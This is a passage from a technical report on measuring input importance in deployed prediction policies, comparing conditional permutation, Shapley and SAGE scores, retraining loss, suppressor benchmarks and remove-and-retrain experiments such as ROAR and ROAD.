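### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation replaces the input with a value that suits the case's other inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a common way to do it:

1. Fit a regression that predicts input j from the other inputs.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value in each case to get a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases and add each one to the prediction for its new case.
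4. Run the policy on the new values and compare the error with the original error, as before.

In the two-input linear policy, the prediction is ρ times the other input, and the residual has variance 1 − ρ². The old and new residuals are unrelated, so the error rises by 2b_j²(1 − ρ²), which is twice the retraining loss.

The factor of two arises because a retrained policy in effect replaces the missing input with its best guess, so its error contains one residual. Conditional permutation adds another case's residual to that guess, so the error contains two. Averaging the policy's output over n such draws reduces the factor from 2 to 1 + 1/n. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, show that under squared error, half the conditional permutation score equals LOCO even for nonlinear policies, provided the policy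 predicts the target as well as any function of the inputs can. An analyst with such a policy and a good model of the inputs can therefore estimate retraining loss without retraining. In their tests on bike-rental data, estimates that required refitting varied more.

A deployed policy may ignore a useful input. Conditional permutation then gives that input a score of 0, no matter how much a newly trained policy would gain from it. An input also scores 0 when the other inputs completely determine it, because there are no residuals to shuffle. An input with an exact duplicate therefore scores 0 even if the policy uses it and ignores the duplicate.

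The method depends on an accurate model of the inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues illustrate this with two strongly correlated inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. Shuffling the residuals produced some values outside that range, so they convert each input to a normal scale, shuffle the residuals there and convert back. The new cases then follow the same distribution as the originals, provided the inputs are jointly Gaussian on the normal scale.

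### Shapley scores

Both kinds of permutation disturb one input while the policy still has all the others. Shapley scores also take account of what an input contributes when others are missing. They come from cooperative game theory, which uses them to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are inputs, and v(S) is the value of having only the set of inputs S. The score averages what input j adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

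φ_j = (1/d) × Σ [v(S with j) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With two inputs this is

φ_1 = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The scores of all inputs add up to the value of having them all, minus the value of having none.

A policy cannot run on part of its inputs, so the analyst has to fill in the missing ones. Marginal removal takes the missing values from randomly chosen cases, while conditional removal takes them from cases that match the known values. The analyst then averages the policy's output over the sampled values.

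The best-known use, SHAP, divides a single score among the inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that for a linear policy with marginal removal, each input receives b_j(x_j − mean of X_j). The insurer's fifth claim scored 0.29, against a mean of 0.22. Its amount of 8 contributes 0.03 × (8 − 4) = 0.12, its disagreement contributes 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.05 and its page count contributes 0. These contributions add up to 0.07, the difference between the claim's score and the mean.

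SAGE divides up the policy's performance over many cases. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define v(S) as the fall in average loss when the policy has the inputs in S, compared with always predicting the mean score. To avoid working through every set, they sample:

1. Choose a case and an order of inputs at random, and record the loss from predicting the mean score.
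2. Reveal the next input in the order. Fill in the others from randomly drawn cases, average the policy's outputs and record the new loss.
3. Credit the fall in loss to the input just revealed, and continue until the policy has every input.
4. Repeat with other cases and orders, and average the credits. Stop when the largest standard error is small, such as 1% of the range of scores.

Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal but use marginal draws in practice, because conditional draws are hard to produce. They acknowledge that the scores then reflect more of the model's mechanism and less of the information in each input.

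For a linear policy that predicts as well as possible, an input's marginal SAGE value under squared error is its weight times its covariance with the policy's score f. With two inputs, v(1) = Var f − b2² and v(2) = Var f − b1², so φ_1 = b1² + ρb1b2 = b1 × Cov(X1, f). An unused proxy gets zero because its weight is zero. A perfect suppressor also gets zero, even though the policy uses it, because its covariance with f is zero.

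With conditional removal, v(S) is the variance that the inputs in S can explain. The two-input formula of Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, then amounts to the average of two familiar quantities:

φ_1 = ½(variance that X1 explains alone + L1)

The proxy therefore gets half of ρ², although the policy ignores it. An input scores zero only if it adds nothing to any set of the other inputs, which is rare when inputs are correlated. Suppose X1 has variance 1, and X2 is X1 plus independent noise of variance 1. X3 adds the same kind of noise to X2, and the target adds it to X3, so the best policy uses only X3. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) reports conditional Shapley scores of 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83 for the three inputs, although X1 and X2 have no retraining loss. It proposes scoring each input by its smallest contribution instead of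 its average, which gives X1 and X2 a score of zero. A perfect suppressor would also score zero, because it contributes nothing alone, but the method assumes that such inputs do not occur.

Owen and Prieur use an extreme example to defend the credit for overlap. The function is 1,000,000 × X1 + X2, where X1 is always 1,000,000 times X2. Conditional Shapley gives the two inputs equal scores, which they find reasonable because either input alone determines the output. Permutation importance is 10²⁴ times as large for X1 as for X2. Both inputs have a deployment correlation of 1 and a retraining loss of 0.

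### The four cases side by side

The table applies each method to the first four cases of the previous section. The Shapley columns use SAGE with squared error.

| Case | Input | r | Retraining loss | Permutation | Conditional permutation | Marginal Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | either | 0.987 | 0.0975 | 2 | 0.195 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Unused proxy | X1, used | 1 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.595 |
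| Unused proxy | X2, unused | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Suppressor | X1 = S + D | 0.707 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Suppressor | X2 = D | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | either | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Permutation importance agrees with each of the two main measures in some cases but not others. It is high for redundant inputs, as is deployment correlation, but retraining loss for these inputs is close to zero. It is also high for the suppressor and the interaction, where retraining loss is high and deployment correlation is zero. This is because permutation importance depends on the weight the policy gives an input, not on whether other inputs could replace it.

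Permutation can also reverse the order given by retraining. In the earlier three-input example, the independent input X3 has the largest retraining loss, but its permutation score is only 0.5, while the overlapping inputs X1 and X2 score 2 each.

Conditional Shapley assigns credit to every input in the table, including the one the policy ignores, so it is a poor test of which inputs the policy uses, though it shows fairly well which inputs carry predictive information.

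### Combinations the policy never met

The main objection to permutation is that it creates cases that could not occur. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the importance score depends partly on arbitrary extrapolation.

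They tested this with ten inputs and a target that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. When the inputs were independent, permutation ranked them by weight for a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network. They then raised the correlation between the first two inputs to 0.9. The linear model still gave the correct order, but the more flexible forest and network ranked the correlated pair above three other inputs with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight 20% larger.

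A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The target was X1 plus noise, and X2 was irrelevant but closely correlated with X1. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on X1. In the corners without data, where one input was high and the other low, some trees relied on X1 and others on X2. Shuffling moved many cases into those corners, so X2 appeared to matter. Neural networks instead made predictions in the corners that varied widely from one trained network to the next.

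Even the sign of a score can depend on how a policy extrapolates. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) uses an input X1 and an input X2 that is 1 when X1 is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies all output X1 when X1 is negative and 2·X1 when it is positive. The first computes X1 + X1·X2, the second is a decision tree that splits on X2 first, and the third is a tree that never uses X2. The policies agree on every case that can occur, but by Rozenfeld's formulas, their marginal Shapley scores for X2 when X1 = −2 are 0.30, −0.90 and 0.

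The usual reply is that these three policies are different functions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a property of the person or object from the number that someone enters into the program. Shuffling changes only the number, so the test doesn't require pregnant men to exist. The test shows how the program's output depends on its input. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) adds that once a model is in use, users and regulators may be interested in its behaviour in hypothetical cases for its own sake.

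The reply is convincing on whether the deployed policy uses an input. Hooker and Mentch's forest did contain splits on X2, so a faulty X2 sensor could change its output. Faults also produce the kind of impossible combination that shuffling creates. The reply is weaker on how much an input matters in normal operation, because much of the score may come from cases the policy will never see. To measure importance in normal operation, an analyst can draw replacement values from similar cases. Rozenfeld did this with French motor-insurance data, where very young drivers rarely have the best claims record. He compared each driver only with others of the same age, which changed the scores for claims record considerably and left most other scores nearly unchanged.

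### Faithful to the model or to the data

Conditional removal avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but when used with Shapley scores it credits inputs the policy does not use. Janzing and colleagues consider this a decisive flaw. In their example, the function returns X1, and X2 is an exact copy of X1. When both equal 1, X2 gets a score of 0.25 under conditional removal and 0 under marginal removal. They also report that marginal removal was more accurate in experiments with linear models, but they measured accuracy against b_j(x_j − mean of X_j), which is the marginal score.

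*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who favour conditional removal in risk management because marginal removal can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both methods.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley scores depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". To test the first aim, they took a model of loan defaults and replaced up to ten of each applicant's inputs with average values, starting with the highest-scoring input. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal scores. To test the second aim, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended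 on 40 of them. They used a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, and the conditional scores found more of the 40 genes than the marginal scores did.

They also trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index as an input. Marginal removal gave body mass index no importance, but conditional removal gave it some because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. They suggest that conditional removal could help detect indirect reliance on a sensitive attribute, but note that ordinary correlation analysis could also find inputs that stand in for it. An auditor with a log of the attribute could use deployment correlation to look for such reliance without modeling how all the inputs depend on each other.

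### Drawing conclusions about the target

Scientists often use importance scores to learn about the world rather than the policy. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows when this is valid. Its clearest rule is that a nonzero conditional permutation score, measured against outcomes, means the input carries information about the target that the other inputs lack. This holds for any policy, good or bad, because without such information the replacement values would have the same relationship to the target as the originals. LOCO supports the same conclusion if both the original and the retrained policy are the best possible.

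A non-zero permutation score does not by itself show that an input is associated with the target. Ewald and colleagues consider two identical inputs that are unrelated to the target, and a policy that computes X1 − X2. The policy's output is always zero, but shuffling X1 breaks the cancellation and raises the squared error from 1 to 3. They therefore infer an association only if the input is also independent of the other inputs given the target.

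In a similar example, a linear model with interactions was trained on 7,000 simulated cases. It included the terms 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2, although X1 and X2 were near-duplicates and unrelated to the target. In normal use the terms cancelled, and the model explained 99.7% of the variance. By the formula above, these terms alone would give each input a permutation score of 2 × 0.36² ≈ 0.26. Each input's deployment correlation and retraining loss should be close to zero, so permutation disagrees with both main measures here. The permutation score correctly indicates that the model's predictions would get worse if one of the two inputs failed, but it would mislead a scientist looking for causes of the target.

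An input that scores zero can still affect the target. It may change how widely the target varies without changing its average. Under squared error, the best policy ignores such an input, so all the permutation methods give it a score of zero.

Ewald and colleagues also conclude that permutation is unsuitable for testing whether an input adds information to the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute this. They prove that the best policy uses an input if and only if it adds information to the others, so shuffling raises the error for exactly those inputs. Permutation and retraining loss for that policy are therefore zero for the same inputs, as they are in the table, although their sizes and rankings can differ. The proof assumes that no input is an exact function of the others and that inputs affect the target's average, not only its spread.

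The correction is sound for an ideal policy, but a trained policy only approximates one. The 0.36 terms show that a policy can predict almost perfectly and still give weight to inputs that add nothing. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore also assume that such reliance disappears as the training data grow. In their tests with several common learners, irrelevant inputs received permutation scores near zero, but an auditor cannot assume the same of a particular policy.

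They extend the same claim to marginal SAGE, where it fails in one direction. An input that the best policy ignores scores zero, but so does the perfect suppressor, although removing it and retraining worsens performance by 0.5. The failure is broader for the simpler version of marginal SAGE that gives the policy one input at a time. Each input in the balanced product then scores zero, although the policy needs both to predict anything.

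## Simulations in which the role of every input is known

Researchers use simulations to check importance scores because the true importances are unknown in real data. They write the rule that generates the data, train a policy on those data and compare its importance scores with the rule. They still have to decide which property of the rule counts as importance, and studies have made different choices.

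### Planted suppressors

Rick Wilming and three colleagues built an influential test for *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* in 2021. They generated images of 8 × 8 pixels, which gave each policy 64 inputs, by this rule:

image = λ1 × signal pattern × class + λ2 × distractor pattern × strength + λ3 × noise

The class is +1 or −1. The signal pattern covers the upper-left and lower-left corners, and the distractor pattern covers the upper-left and upper-right corners. The distractor's strength varies at random, independently of the class. The upper-right pixels are therefore suppressors, which a classifier can use to subtract the distractor from the upper-left corner. The team generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions on 800 images from each dataset.

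They counted a pixel as important if the signal pattern covered it. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked an important pixel above an unimportant one, which is 0.5 by chance. At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were nearly always right, the covariance pattern scored close to 1. Permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, as did LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single case. SHAP did moderately well. Permutation importance rated the lower-left corner, which contains signal and no distractor, as less important than the upper-right corner. They did not test retraining loss.

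Correlation came second to the covariance pattern, but the paper is unclear about which correlation it tested. Its formula correlates each pixel with the model's output, as deployment correlation does, while its results refer to a correlation with the class label. For a linear model, FIRM, another method in the test, divides a pixel's covariance with the output by the pixel's standard deviation. This ranks pixels exactly as deployment correlation does, and the grades depend only on ranks. FIRM was among the best methods, so deployment correlation probably did better than the "correlation" result suggests.

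Later benchmarks moved to nonlinear problems. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for such tests that includes XAI-TRIS, a set of images containing Tetris shapes. In the simplest version, a T shape marks one class and an L shape marks the other. Other versions multiply the shape into the background, or move and rotate it at random. In the XOR version, both shapes appear in every image. One class has both shapes added to the background or both subtracted from it, and the other class has one added and one subtracted. Smoothing the background makes neighbouring pixels correlate, which turns background pixels near a shape into suppressors.

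In the XOR version, as in the product of two balanced inputs discussed earlier, no single pixel is associated with the class. The designers therefore dropped the 2021 requirement that important pixels have such an association, and they count every pixel in the shapes as important. The ordinary covariance pattern of a good classifier would be close to zero everywhere.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested their local version of the covariance pattern on these images, using 40,000 images per dataset and networks that were more than 90% accurate. It clearly outperformed the other explanation methods on the XOR images and on the moved and rotated shapes. But when the shapes moved over a smoothed background, simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the network, did as well or better. A method can therefore score well on this benchmark by finding the shape in the image, even if it provides no information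 about the model. The researchers also tuned each method's settings by comparing its output with the true pixels on validation images. An analyst of a real policy could not do this.

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried to remove suppression before training by whitening the images, which replaces the pixels with uncorrelated mixtures of them. They tested five transformations, one of which removes the correlation only partly, with 16 explanation methods and three types of model. Smoothing the background lowered the average precision of the explanations, and the three best transformations brought it back almost to its level with unsmoothed backgrounds. The gains varied by method and model. Whitening requires training a new model on the transformed inputs, so it cannot be used to explain a policy already in service.

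### Credit that shrinks with correlation

Du and colleagues ran simulations that focus on redundancy and proxies. They compared LOCO and two variants of it with conditional Shapley scores and their own disentangled importance. Each simulation used 2,000 cases, 100 repetitions and random forests, with correlations of 0.2 and 0.8 in the first three data rules.

Their first rule was Y = 5·X1 plus noise, with ten inputs. X2 correlated with X1 but did not appear in the rule. At a correlation of 0.2, all the methods identified X1. At 0.8, LOCO assigned X1 much less importance. The formula derived earlier predicts this, since the loss of 25(1 − ρ²) falls from 24 to 9 while the coefficient stays at 5. Disentangled importance should fall only from 24.5 to 17 for X1, and rise from 0.5 to 8 for X2. The rescaled LOCO of Verdinelli and Wasserman also fell in the simulation. In theory it stays at 25 for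 a linear rule, so the random forests probably caused the drop.

The second rule was Y = 5·cos(X1) + 5·cos(X2) plus noise, so both inputs mattered equally. As the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the variance of the signal grows from 10.4 to 16.2, but the ideal retraining loss for each input falls from 5.0 to 3.0. Du and colleagues found that LOCO and Shapley scores both understated the inputs' importance. LOCO's understatement follows from its definition. Exact Shapley scores must add up to the full variance of the signal, so the shortfall in the study's Shapley scores was an estimation error.

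The third rule used one product of two inputs when X3 was positive and another when X3 was negative. Disentangled importance ranked the inputs in the order its definition requires, but its values were slightly too low because the forests had not fully learned the interactions.

The fourth rule was again Y = 5·X1, but X2 was now 3·X1² plus noise. LOCO assigned nearly all the importance to X1, while Shapley and disentangled importance also assigned some to X2. X2 narrows down the size of X1, which is why Du and colleagues defend crediting it, but it gives no information about the sign of X1 and so does not help predict Y under squared error. Its exact conditional Shapley score, its deployment correlation with the best policy and its retraining loss are all zero.

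An input can also matter without being correlated with the target. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) includes a simulation with 500 cases and 100 inputs in which the target is X1² and X2 is a proxy that has correlation ρ with X1. Stronger correlation made the proxy harder to separate from the real signal. Deployment correlation would miss X1, because a Gaussian input has zero correlation with its own square. The ideal retraining loss for X1 is 2(1 − ρ⁴), which is still 0.69 when ρ is 0.9, and the loss for X2 is zero.

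Du and colleagues argue that people who interpret a model usually want to know which inputs carry the predictive signal, even if several inputs share it. They therefore require an input's score to be positive whenever it carries signal, even if the other inputs make it redundant. If two inputs are exact copies, their measure gives each credit for the whole signal, while LOCO gives each none. Their example is genetics, where many genes in a pathway are active together and a biologist may want to find the whole group.

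This is a good argument for studying a biological pathway, but the simulations cannot show which kind of score is better for interpretation in general, because the requirement Du and colleagues set already favors shared credit.

### Noisy copies

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, planted a redundant pair of inputs in data for a forecasting network. The pair were equally noisy copies of a hidden signal that drove the target, and six more inputs were noise. They masked inputs by replacing them with their training averages, and defined the pair's joint value as the rise in squared error from masking both copies. They computed their leave-one-out score by masking parts of the input one at a time without retraining the network, so it is a frozen-policy score, even though its name resembles LOCO.

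For the best linear forecaster, if each copy has weight w and variance 1, masking one raises the squared error by w² and masking both raises it by 2w²(1 + ρ). The two separate scores therefore add up to 1/(1 + ρ) of the joint value. Removing one copy and retraining raises the error by w²(1 − ρ²), so with retraining the two scores add up to only 1 − ρ of the joint value. The table compares these predictions with the measured results, given as means and standard deviations over ten seeds.

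| Correlation between copies | Leave-one-out, measured | Masking, linear prediction | Retraining, linear prediction | Shapley, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% ± 3 | 51% | 2% | 104% ± 8 |
| 0.80 | 42% ± 8 | 56% | 20% | 109% ± 10 |
| 0.20 | 84% ± 32 | 83% | 80% | 72% ± 47 |

In the linear case, masking one of two near-identical copies removes about half of the forecast and raises squared error by about a quarter as much as masking both. The increases from masking each copy separately therefore add up to only about half the joint increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute the missing half to the remaining copy compensating for the masked one. This is only partly right, because a frozen network cannot give the remaining copy more weight, as a retrained one could.

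Each of two noisy copies contains some information that the other lacks. Averaging them cancels part of the noise, so the best forecaster uses both equally. Compared with using one copy, using both increases the variance explained by 11% at a correlation of 0.80 and by 1% at 0.98. Retraining loss is therefore small but not zero. With exact copies, retraining loss is zero and every division of the weight between them fits the data equally well. One network might split the weight equally and another might put it all on one copy. The leave-one-out scores would then add up to half of the joint value for the first network and all of it for the second, although the two networks make identical forecasts.

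The Shapley scores in the table treat each input at each time step as a separate player. For the highly correlated pairs, they came close to the joint value. But when the researchers treated each input's whole history as one player and calculated the scores exactly, the pair's scores summed to 347% of its joint value. This can happen because Shapley scores have a fixed total over all players, which doesn't determine the total for any one pair.

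### Many weak correlations

Even modest correlations between inputs can disturb a ranking. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog by Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino simulated 50,000 cases with 50 inputs. The target was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one version. In the other, their correlations had a median size of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit-risk and economic data.

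They trained a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, and ranked the inputs by SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence, which shows how the average prediction changes with one input. They compared these rankings with that of the true coefficients using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Over 500 repetitions, agreement on the top ten inputs was close to 1 when the inputs were independent. When the inputs were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three inputs with the largest coefficients fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

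The authors conclude that these methods are unreliable with realistic data. Their results support this if the aim is to recover the rule behind the data, but are weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the trained models. A random forest may divide its reliance among correlated inputs differently from the rule, and an accurate description of the forest would then disagree with the true coefficients. Linear regression is a useful check because, with 50,000 cases, its weights should be close to those coefficients. Permutation importance for a linear model depends only on an input's weight and variance, so if the inputs have equal variances, correlation should barely affect the ranking. A large fall for linear regression would therefore need another explanation.

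The study did not test either of the report's two main measures, but weak correlations between inputs would probably distort deployment correlation badly. Suppose all 50 weights are 1 or −1 at random and every pair of inputs correlates at 0.2 or −0.2. An input's own weight contributes 1 to its covariance with the score, while the other 49 inputs together typically contribute about 0.2 × √49 = 1.4 in either direction. Deployment correlation could therefore be misleading about the weights even when a log shows no strongly correlated pairs. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting importance for groups of related inputs, though they admit that defining the groups can itself be a research task.

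### Four truths for the same data

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, avoided choosing a single truth. They calculated four for each data rule: whether the rule needs the input, how much the input predicts alone, how much it adds to all the others, and its conditional Shapley score. Their inputs included redundant pairs that entered the rule as an average, signals with unused proxies, and pure noise. For their linear rule with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, the formulas from earlier sections give these values:

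| Input | Needed by the rule | Predicts alone | Adds to the others | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either redundant input | yes | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.475 |
| Signal with a proxy | yes | 1 | 0.19 | 0.595 |
| Unused proxy | no | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Noise | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a policy that has learned this rule, the "predicts alone" column gives the squared deployment correlation times the variance of the score, and the next column gives the retraining loss. A score of 0.81 for the proxy is correct as a measure of how well it predicts alone, but a serious false alarm as a measure of retraining loss.

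The simulation covered 48 combinations of data rule, sample size, number of inputs and correlation, with 50 repetitions of each. The six learners were three kinds of boosted trees, a penalized linear model called the elastic net, and two tabular foundation models, one of them a version of TabPFN. If a rule needed k inputs, the researchers took the k inputs that each importance score ranked highest and checked how many of them were ones the rule needed. With the foundation models and boosted trees, on average 94% to 99% of the inputs that LOCO ranked highest were correct for the linear rule and for a rule with thresholds. For a rule made only of products, the average was 79% to 83%.

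Failures often came from the learner. LOCO with the elastic net was only 37% correct on the product rule, because a linear model cannot learn products. Under that rule, retraining on one input at a time should have given every input a score of zero. The foundation models came fairly close, but the absolute scores for the boosted trees totaled 1.7 to 6.5 times the variance of the target. The researchers had reused settings tuned for the full set of inputs, which probably made the single-input models overfit. Repeating the tuning after each removal, as in the earlier procedure, guards against this.

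These errors are clear because the researchers specified the correct answers in advance. Repeating the simulations could not show which column of the table uses the right definition of importance. The suppressor benchmarks have the same limit, since their designers decided beforehand that assigning importance to a suppressor is an error.

To test whether a score describes what a policy computes, researchers need to know the rule the policy uses as well as the rule that generated the data. Zhao and colleagues tested their scores on linear forecasters trained on three real datasets. The weights of a linear forecaster determine the exact Shapley value of every input for each forecast, and the sampled scores had a correlation of 1.00 with these exact values. This confirms that the sampling was accurate, but not that a Shapley value is the right quantity to compute.

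## Remove-and-retrain experiments on trained networks

Photographs and sensor records have no planted rule to check importance scores against, so many researchers who study networks trained on real data use retraining instead. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version for deep networks called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It grades attribution methods, which score every pixel of an image by its importance to a network's output. If a method finds the pixels that matter, a new network trained and tested on images without those pixels should classify them badly.

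### How ROAR works

1. Train a network, and use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Make separate versions of the dataset with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on each version, and record its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
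4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels, and with pixels chosen by a simple edge filter. Neither control uses the network, so a good attribution method should lower accuracy more than both.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three image datasets, the largest being ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images. They also ran a reverse test that kept the high-scoring pixels, and the two tests together required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks.

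The researchers retrained the networks because a frozen network can fail on altered images for two reasons. The images may have lost information, or they may look unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, the frozen network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the frozen network's failure therefore came from the images looking unlike its training data.

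On the frozen network, the basic attribution methods all seemed to work. After retraining, three popular ones (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than random choice, and usually worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, did not help. One variant that squares the noisy scores before averaging and another that takes their variance both did far better than random choice.

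According to Hooker and colleagues, if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or the same information may remain elsewhere in the image. They removed pixels in stages partly because they expected accuracy to drop sharply once the last of a set of redundant pixels was gone.

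They also warn that if a model selects its own inputs and ignores the rest, an analyst should mask the ignored inputs before retraining, because otherwise the new model may start to use them. This is the problem of the unused proxy in the earlier example, where the proxy correlates at 0.9 with the one input that the policy uses. The loss from removing that input is 0.19 if the learner can switch to the proxy and 1 if it can't. The smaller figure is right for someone who wants to save money on sensors, while the larger one measures how much the deployed policy would lose if it couldn't start using inputs it now ignores.

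Hooker and colleagues tested a linear model with 16 inputs. By design, only four of the inputs contained the signal, and the other twelve were removed first. The frozen model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until informative inputs were removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the frozen test is misleading, but the frozen model did use the twelve inputs. Their formula adds a shared disturbance to all 16 inputs, so a least-squares model gives weight to the twelve as suppressors, using them to cancel the disturbance. The retrained models kept their accuracy because the four informative inputs can cancel most of the disturbance among themselves.

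### Masks that leak the answer

ROAR removes different pixels from each image, so the pattern of gaps can itself carry information. Ordinary retraining loss does not have this weakness, because it is measured by removing the same input from every case. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method masks the object, and the new network can then read the answer from the position of the gap. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this as a spurious correlation between the mask and the label, which prevents the test from measuring how much information the removed pixels held.

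Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out the size of the effect. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

ROAR's outcome depends on the left side of the equation. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The last is the information the mask would add to what is already in the altered image. If every gap has the same fixed colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and does not offset the second.

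To see how much a mask can reveal, the researchers trained networks on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, against about 85% for networks trained on the full images. The leak also made the rankings of methods depend on the order in which pixels were removed. One version of SmoothGrad ranked last of four methods when the researchers removed the most important pixels first, but ranked first when they started with the least important. Across eight methods, the rankings from the two orders of removal had a correlation of −0.01.

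Their remedy, called ROAD, fills each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, so that a network can't easily detect it. The correlation between the two orders rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also came to agree closely, at 0.84 for one order and 0.94 for the other, and the version without retraining took 33 seconds per method instead of more than an hour. Rong and colleagues conclude that evaluators can skip the retraining. This is reasonable for ranking attribution methods on images, where neighbouring pixels supply plausible replacements. But the results don't show that a frozen-policy score can replace the retraining loss of a particular input, because a deployed policy may ignore an input that a new policy would use.

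### Why blurring improves the grade

A later objection, first posted in 2023, applies to both ROAR and ROAD. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map without using the network or the image therefore cannot add information about the network, so a better score after blurring is not evidence of a better explanation.

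Blurring the maps improved their grades in nearly every comparison. Song and colleagues compared blurred and original maps on three image datasets, with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons per kind of blur. Under ROAR, one kind of blur improved the grade in 76 comparisons and the other in 74. Under ROAD, the figures were 78 and 76.

They also give an example with two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the label is the value of pixel 1. An attribution map marks pixel 1 or pixel 2 as important, depending on the model and the explanation method. If it marks each half the time, removing the marked pixel leaves pixel 1 in half the images, and a retrained classifier can be right 75% of the time. If the map is then processed so that it always marks pixel 1, it no longer depends on the model, yet the retrained classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, the best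 possible ROAR score. The processed map scores better because the task requires pixel 1, whatever the model used. Like retraining loss, ROAR measures what a new learner needs.

Blur probably helps on real photographs because neighbouring pixels are redundant. On a set of bird pictures, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. Scattered gaps leave neighbours that can fill in for the missing pixels, while a rectangle removes many of those neighbours too. Blurred maps produce gaps more like rectangles, so removing the same number of pixels lowers accuracy more.

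*Local Additive Feature Attribution* nevertheless calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests, because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, and notes that the computation it requires has kept it to small experiments. ROAR's finding that images stay classifiable with most of their pixels removed still holds despite the objections, but a good ROAR score is weaker evidence that an attribution method describes the network accurately. Removing a whole input from every case prevents the mask from leaking information, but the remaining inputs may still carry the same information as the one removed.

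### Ten satellite bands

Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Explainability*, applied the test to whole inputs. Their network identifies crops from satellite images of French farmland. The inputs are ten spectral bands, from visible blue to shortwave infrared, recorded between 38 and 61 times over each of 2,433 patches of land. Importance scores for such bands can influence decisions about which bands future sensors should record, and retraining loss is the relevant measure for those decisions.

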